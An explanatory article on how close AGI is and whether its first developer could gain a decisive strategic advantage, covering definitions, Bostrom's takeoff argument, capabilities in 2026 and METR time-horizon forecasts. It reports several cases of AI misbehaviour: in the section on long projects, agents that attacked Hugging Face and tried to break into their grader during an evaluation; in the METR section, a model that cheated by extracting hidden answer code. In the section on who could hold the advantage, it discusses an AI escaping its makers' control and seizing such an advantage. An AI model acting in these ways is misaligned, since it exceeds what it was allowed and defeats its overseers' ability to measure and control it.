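# How close general AI is, and whether its first developer could gain a decisive advantage

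## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. OpenAI's mission is to build it, and other large developers in the United States and China are also trying to. Some developers, officials and researchers believe that AGI is near and that its first developer could gain an advantage no rival could reverse. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

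*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest form of the belief the "dominance doctrine". It is a chain of predictions, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. The first is that AI systems will do most or all of the work of AI research within a few years. Progress would then compound, so that even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would use its systems for new weapons and mass production until it could disable every opponent's defences with little loss to itself, and it would then stay dominant permanently.

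### What counts as AGI

People use "AGI" to mean quite different things, and the choice of definition can change its expected date by years. Benjamin Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 to contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that plays chess and does little else.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, based on mental abilities rather than jobs, in which an AI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each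 domain is worth 10%, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, meaning the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores mainly show how the test works.

"Stricter" here means broader. A system that beat people at most paid work but could not form lasting memories would meet OpenAI's definition and fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A system could also score 100% on their test and still lose to specialists at most jobs, because a well-educated adult is usually not a tax lawyer or a chip designer. They accept this, since they are measuring human-level AI and leave "economy-level" AI to others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that their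 test also leaves out the capacity to act autonomously. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in how much power AI could give its developer, because an AI that only answers when asked is a much weaker tool than one that can run a project alone.

Other definitions are stricter still. Rendall and colleagues require an AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale on which "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between the two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Two people who agree on every fact about AI progress could therefore give dates five years apart because they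 define AGI differently.

The term AGI is sometimes used more loosely than this. According to Tech Trenches, citing an Axios report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked about AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", though OpenAI's charter still contained the old definition.

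Superintelligence, a further stage, is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most versions of the claim depend on superintelligence for the decisive advantage. AGI in the weaker senses would give its owner the equivalent of a very large, cheap staff, which would be valuable but would not obviously let the owner defeat any rival.

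### What "decisive" means

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the same book. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People who talk about "winning" at AI usually mean much less than that.

A developer can lead the market without having a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of reading-group notes on the book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity, but nobody gains control of the world because many different parties run the copies. Grace adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

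A real head start can also be temporary. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to gain one. But it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Military superiority isn't enough by itself either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have fought off attempts at contact, though Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. These examples also assume that the stronger side must impose its will by morally acceptable means. Bostrom's definition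 has no such condition, and a less scrupulous actor would need a smaller advantage.

A developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability. Lead time is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. If progress speeds up, the gap can grow even while the lead time stays the same. With a six-month lead, the leader is twice as good as the follower at an ability that doubles every six months, but 64 times as good if it doubles every month.

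### Bostrom's argument

Much of Bostrom's original case depends on how long the "takeoff" from human-level AI to strong superintelligence would last, compared with the usual delay between a leader and its nearest rival. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile, the delay was roughly one to four months in three cases and three to five years in the other three. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

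The middle case is the interesting one. Let takeoff last a year, and let the leader start six months ahead. Nine months in, the leader reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Strong superintelligence takes only three months more. At that moment the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The lead time has not changed at all, but one side has superintelligence and the other has something near human level. Bostrom concludes that the leader could now disable its competitors. (The example takes it for granted that a few months of sole possession would be enough for that, which is a large assumption.)

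Bostrom grants that copying works against the leader, but he thinks the effect may weaken when the gap gets wide, because a follower too far behind can no longer use what it copies.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a contribution to Grace's notes that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the tools make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a 100-fold rise, so the objection gets weaker as the leading projects grow.

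In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a related objection he had heard several times. The objection is that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that other projects will always be only slightly behind, and that coalitions will form to balance whoever is in front. The last part is about politics, so evidence on the speed of AI research would not answer it.

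### Who could hold it

The holder of a decisive advantage might be a company, a state, a coalition or the AI system itself. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government decided what to do with the bomb. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any AI project on their territory that looks close to takeoff, so a company's lead could easily pass to a state.

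*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a country, coalition or company could become dominant by economic means. It finds that a coalition is the most likely to do so, specifically the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output. It considers a single company less likely to succeed than a country, though still "strikingly plausible". In every case, it regards the spread of technology to followers as the main obstacle.

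Humans can hold the advantage only if the AI obeys them. Amadori and colleagues write that people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction disagree on this point. Both groups expect superintelligence soon, but the second thinks its makers will lose control of it. The AI would then hold the advantage. Bostrom also thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, because caution, moral rules or doubts about the outcome often hold people back but need not hold back a machine.

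A developer that used a decisive advantage could create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

### The five steps

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. General capability is near. AGI arrives within a few years, in a sense of the word strong enough to support the later steps.
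2. Someone has a real lead. One developer is clearly ahead at that point, and not just on a benchmark or for a few weeks.
3. The lead grows faster than diffusion erodes it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through copying, trade, theft or rediscovery.
4. The lead converts into power. Better AI has to become military force, or economic strength of the kind that RAND, a US research organisation, calls a decisive economic advantage, where a lead feeds on itself until no follower can catch up.
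5. Nobody stops it. Rival states, the leader's own government and coalitions of the weaker all fail to block the process in time.

These claims are about the actual situation. Mateusz distinguishes the "theoretical" thesis, that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage, from the "practical" thesis, that the United States can get it under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. The theoretical thesis could well be true even if the practical one is false. Advocates of racing usually argue about whether to race without directly discussing either thesis.

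The probability that all five steps hold is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2), and so on to the fifth step. Each factor after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps, so it can differ greatly from the probability someone would give that step in isolation.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 50%. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be very good at AI research. Each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the steps are independent within each case. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is ½ × (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), or about 30%, nearly ten times the 3% for fully independent steps.

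Some of the real links work like this. AI that is good at AI research would bring AGI sooner and could also widen the leader's margin, and a wider margin makes conversion easier and resistance harder. Other links have the opposite effect. If AGI is visibly close, rivals have a reason to spend, spy or sabotage, so the fifth step becomes less likely as the first comes to look more likely. And if AGI comes soon because well-known methods were enough to build it, followers can probably use those methods too. With enough links of this second kind, the true figure could fall below 3%. The only firm limit is that the whole chain can't be more probable than its least probable step.

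### Soon and decisive are separate questions

The first step is about timing, and the other four are mostly about consequences. If a model scored 100% on Hendrycks's test tomorrow, that would largely settle the first step, but we would learn almost nothing about whether a rival could match the model four months later. People can therefore accept or reject the claims about timing and consequences separately, which gives four positions, and someone holds a view close to each.

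Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks that general AI is close and that its first developer could gain a decisive advantage. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

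In 2014, Bostrom considered a decisive advantage a serious possibility but left open when AGI would arrive. He observed that forecasters had been placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. His argument depends on how fast takeoff goes, so it would apply equally well if takeoff began in 2030 or 2090.

Mateusz comes closest to the "soon but not decisive" position, doubting the practical thesis but insisting that AI could still be a catastrophic risk in the near term. A system might be able to wreck or destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably give one side control of the world. The fit is loose, since Mateusz is leaving this position open more than predicting when general AI will arrive.

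People who answer no to both questions hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine". They generally expect slower progress. They think AI will take over many human tasks and may concentrate wealth badly, but will not produce a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Their views vary widely, and some expect nearly complete automation of human work, with people staying in the economy only as owners and consumers.

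## What current AI systems can and cannot do

The AI systems of 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but they also miscounted coffee mugs. They are a good test of the view, held by many people who expect AGI within a few years, that developers already have the methods they need and mostly require more computing power and engineering.

### How developers build them

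A leading AI system starts as a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents and adjusts the weights after each error. Predicting the next line of a proof or a court ruling takes some grasp of mathematics or law, so the model learns about a wide range of subjects without anyone teaching it each one separately.

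Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For code, the grader can run the program. Developers also let the model use more computation on each answer, so it can reason at length, try several approaches and drop the ones that fail.

To turn the model into an agent, developers give it tools, such as a command line and a file system, and let it act step by step until the job is done. Agents can also work in teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents working on one problem through a shared database. Better tools, context and feedback can improve an agent's performance a good deal without changing the model's weights. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study in which they raised the Chinese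 model GLM-5.1's score on 100 software tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%.

Benaich, who invests in AI companies, expects many of today's weaknesses to disappear as models and tools improve together. The best argument for this is the record so far, since models now approach the ceiling within months on tests that were supposed to challenge them for years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

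People who argue that current AI systems lack something needed for general AI usually start with learning on the job, on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. A new employee gets better over six months, but an agent starts each job with the same weights, plus whatever notes it can look up. Notes and shared databases are a workaround that works well for facts, but it is much less clear whether they can convey a skill, such as sensing which customers are bluffing.

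Dependable judgment, which includes noticing one's own mistakes and knowing when to stop or ask, is the other common candidate. Benaich wants to see agents develop "scientific taste", the ability to pick promising experiments and abandon a familiar approach when it isn't working. He suspects they may have to learn it from the failures and rejected alternatives that published papers leave out. If so, more pretraining on published text would not be enough, though the same training methods might still work on records that include them.

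### Three results in mathematics

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from mathematics. By July 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Fable had turned up a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that move each point of a space to another point, where every new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. It held that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. Here is the map that refutes it in three dimensions, as Tao (2026) gives it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, with the variables renamed:

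F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume around a point, equals −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. But F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed from there. Anyone can check this by hand, but finding the map is much harder. For a general map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, and each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The two-dimensional case is still open.

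Formalising a proof requires a different ability. It means writing out every step so precisely that a computer can check it. Mathematicians do this in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code and a small core program, the kernel, checks each inference. They had long wanted to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and its 129 pages took other mathematicians months to verify. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a multi-year community effort in 2024 to formalise the theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had done it in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

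The agents showed that they could keep an enormous argument consistent over many days with little help, but they did not have to discover why the theorem is true, because Wiles had already done that. The method soon got faster. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and reproduced the result with general-purpose tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours.

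The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line in the complex plane. If they do, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude failed to prove it, but in the attempt raised the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it came as Lean code, with no paper.

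The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, correctly expresses the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools showed that the code proves exactly that statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the underlying logic. These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true.

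The AI's share of the achievement is harder to determine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's own account of steering the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and of Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of repeated expert guidance. By contrast, Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 370 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. So AI can now produce new mathematics with hardly any human help, and it can contribute to the deepest mathematics when an expert works alongside it. These results are astonishing, but a system that found and pursued a problem on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis alone would be stronger evidence of AGI.

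### Breadth outside mathematics

Chess programs were superhuman for decades without being general, so success in one field doesn't show that a system is general. But a single current model can do well in many fields. Anthropic reports that during testing, Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general-purpose research model that took under four weeks to rewrite more than 30 programs for predicting and designing molecules, making them about four times faster on average.

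ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar situations with small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Fable 5.2 scored a record 81%. This is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what was in their training data. It is weaker evidence that they can learn on the job, because what a model works out during a game does not change its weights and is lost afterwards unless something records it.

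### Easy questions and honest ignorance

An AI system's skill at hard tasks predicts its skill at easy ones less reliably than a person's does. A person who can do research-level mathematics, for example, can almost always count mugs on a table. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, a seed question and three close variants, and the models had to answer each question repeatedly.

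On Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam", the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Given four tries, all five models could solve every family, so they have the ability but don't use it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, probably because a model that misreads a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading.

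Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected for model errors, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore show where models are weak, not how often an ordinary user would see them fail. People aren't perfectly consistent either, and the questions only had to be ones that most people can answer. Still, an employer would worry about an accountant who misread one page in thirty, even if the rest of the work was excellent.

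A model's errors are more worrying if it never indicates uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

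These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to. If a model knew 80 answers out of 100 and had a 59% rate on the rest, it would give about 12 wrong answers and decline to answer 8 times. If Google can get the rate down to 4%, bluffing is avoidable in language models, and other developers could presumably reduce it too. But GPT-6.2 Astra has the worst rate of the four and the best score on Humanity's First Exam, so different kinds of reliability don't necessarily improve together.

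### Robots and long projects

AI is weakest in the physical world. Benaich thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to the 2019 language model that could write a plausible paragraph but was not much use for work. Skild's robot model S1, trained on 100,000 hours of data, can attempt an unfamiliar task after a video demonstration, with no change to its weights. It scored 66% on a measure that counts success step by step, while a version that took its instructions in words, trained on the same data with the same computing power, scored 9%. A robot that scores 66% still needs human supervision. This limitation doesn't affect whether AI meets the definition of AGI used here, which covers only cognitive work, but it matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to use AI to gain industrial or military power.

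Long projects are hard for AI because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and nobody catches the failures. The whole project then succeeds 0.99²⁰⁰ of the time, or about 13%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the project succeeds about 82% of the time. This example is simplified, since real agents catch many of their mistakes, but it shows why a small gain in reliability can make much longer work possible. It also shows why the length of task that AI can finish, a measure forecasters often use, can rise so fast.

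Agents also need to stay on the right task. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets had nothing to do with the task. The agents also tried to break into the grader that was scoring them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The agents were clearly capable of long, coordinated work, but they lacked the judgment to see that nobody wanted this, or perhaps they didn't care.

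In research, agents do best on short cycles with a clear score. Benaich's example is autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats the process overnight. People still set the larger direction. Even at Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of the measured AI research and development in August, researchers chose the tasks and supervised the work.

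### Why checkable answers make such a difference

For most of the successes above, a computer or a quick calculation can establish whether the answer is right. This helps in training AI because reinforcement learning needs a score, and a proof checker can give exact scores millions of times with little computation. No comparable grader exists for a merger strategy or a peace proposal, whose results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck.

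A checker also helps when the system is in use. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a thousand. If Lean tests each attempt, 5,000 tries give a better than 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof. Without a checker, the same model leaves its user with 5,000 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong. So an impressive result in mathematics may come from a model with a modest success rate and a checker that rejects every invalid proof, but Lean can't check work in management or diplomacy this way.

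Developers can have a second model grade open-ended work against written criteria. This helps as long as the grader can tell good work from work that merely looks good. The Hugging Face incident shows how far agents may go to get a score by means other than good work.

AI is noticeably worse at the open-ended part of mathematics, which includes understanding why a theorem is true, which ideas are new and where they lead. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts complains in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that OpenAI spread its October results over 719 documents without properly crediting earlier ideas, and that some contain errors serious enough for a retraction. In September, OpenAI had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster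 math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with the announcement does not match the written one, so a computer can certify the code without checking the written explanation.

The Riemann proof is an extreme case, with written versions running to more than 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, and puts the Riemann proof last. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it solved chess. The answer might soon be yes if mathematics were only a list of true statements, but it is also a body of understanding that people share, so a certified proof that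 nobody can follow leaves much of the work undone.

Optimists reply that the gap has been closing, and some evidence supports them. The proof at the top of Tao's ranking concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it with heavy AI assistance, and people can read it. AI is also making more work checkable. In November, agents formalised the whole of Wiles's argument in little more than a day, when a year earlier no computer could have verified it. Outside mathematics, Benaich cites an OpenAI study in which agent use grew fastest among people who don't write software, including those in legal, sales and recruiting jobs, and most of their work can't be checked against a correct answer.

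Growing use shows that people find agents helpful with open-ended work, but not that agents could do it alone, since a lawyer or recruiter still checks the results. The electronic devices and the faster biology programs don't settle that question either, because it is easy to test whether a device works or to time a program. A long record of agents running businesses or research programmes for months without correction, and performing as well as good human teams, would settle it. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is probably narrowing, but the evidence for success on checkable tasks is far stronger.

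### Which definitions of AGI are nearly met

Legg's "minimal AGI", set at the level of a typical person, is the closest to being met. On written questions, the best models are nearly at that level, and well above it in many subjects. They still fall short at reading images reliably and remembering what they learn, which typical people do without effort.

Current AI systems are further from passing Hendrycks and colleagues' test than their mathematical ability would suggest, because strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. A system that still scored zero on long-term memory storage would lose that domain's 10% of the marks, however good it was at mathematics. A method that let models learn from experience after release could quickly close much of the gap.

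Current AI systems do not meet OpenAI's definition of general AI, which requires autonomy and covers most paid work. They outperform people at a growing share of technical work, but mostly under supervision. If physical work counts, the limits of current robotics are enough to keep them from meeting the definition. Rendall and colleagues require AI to match the most competent humans, which it has done in parts of mathematics and programming. There is no comparable evidence for teaching, negotiation or running an organisation.

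Legg's "full AGI" must also produce new scientific theories. The Riemann proof is a real step towards that, but an expert guided it, and a theory of nature has to agree with experiments as well as be logically sound. Superintelligence is even further off. AI systems in December 2026 are better than almost everyone at some tasks and unreliable at a few that children can do.

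## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Forecasts current at the end of 2026 put the arrival of general AI between 2027 and 2047. The range is wide partly because forecasters define general AI differently and partly because they use quite different methods. Some extend a trend, which works only if the trend measures an ability that matters and continues at the same pace. Others model how much AI will speed up AI research, and have to guess at numbers that only a few companies could measure. Those who survey AI researchers assume that people who do the research are also good at predicting its progress. Those who ask the heads of AI companies assume that what these executives see in unreleased models outweighs what they stand to gain from a bold answer.

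### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them, then runs an AI agent on each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

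P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the time horizon. The number k sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

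*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It has grown faster with more recent models. METR currently estimates that it has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The longest horizon listed there is 16 hours or more, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

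If the growth continues, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting value and d is the doubling time in months. A working month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so getting there takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling that is 14 months, which puts a one-month horizon in mid-2027. At seven months per doubling it is 24 months, or spring 2028. In January 2026 one of the main authors of the original paper still gave 2030 as the date on the long-run trend, in a note on the method's limits from METR (2026).

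The starting value is less certain than it looks in the formula. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even at a fixed four months per doubling, a horizon of one working month could be 6 to 17 months away. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the estimate was 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours, well over a working month, with them counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

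The slope of the trend is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A consistent error in those human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at the recent pace that would move the date of any milestone by only about five months.

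### Why the trend might mislead

An exponential forecast could easily be too slow. A general AI could presumably do any task that a person can, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a curve that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity. The doublings therefore have to come faster at some point. There is very little data on how sharply they will speed up, and according to the same METR author, this one parameter can move the date of full coding automation in a leading forecasting model from 2028 to 2050.

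It could also be too fast, because the tasks behind the trend are cleaner than most work. A computer can score them, so developers can train on very similar ones. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. At the start of 2026, none of its tasks involved interacting with another person, so it's hard to know what a horizon of several months would mean for a job that consists largely of meetings. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often take it to show that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

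Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed this range some time ago, so the finding doesn't suggest a coming slowdown, but it does make the early part of the trend a poor guide to future progress.

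In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests include much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models did badly on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Around the same time, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an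 employee.

A one-month horizon in 2027 or 2028 would thus be remarkable for software, but it would not meet any current definition of AGI. To get from that horizon to AGI, forecasters need an argument about what happens once AI can do long software projects.

### Modelling the automation of AI research

The usual argument is that AI research is mostly software work, so AI that is good at software will speed up the development of the other abilities general AI needs. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used this argument to forecast dates. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

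The group forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would prefer its AIs alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is about as demanding as Rendall and colleagues' definition of AGI.

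In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple way to forecast when the first milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive. The method assumes that if AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of u, the gain over no speed-up, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that u was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. With those guesses, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

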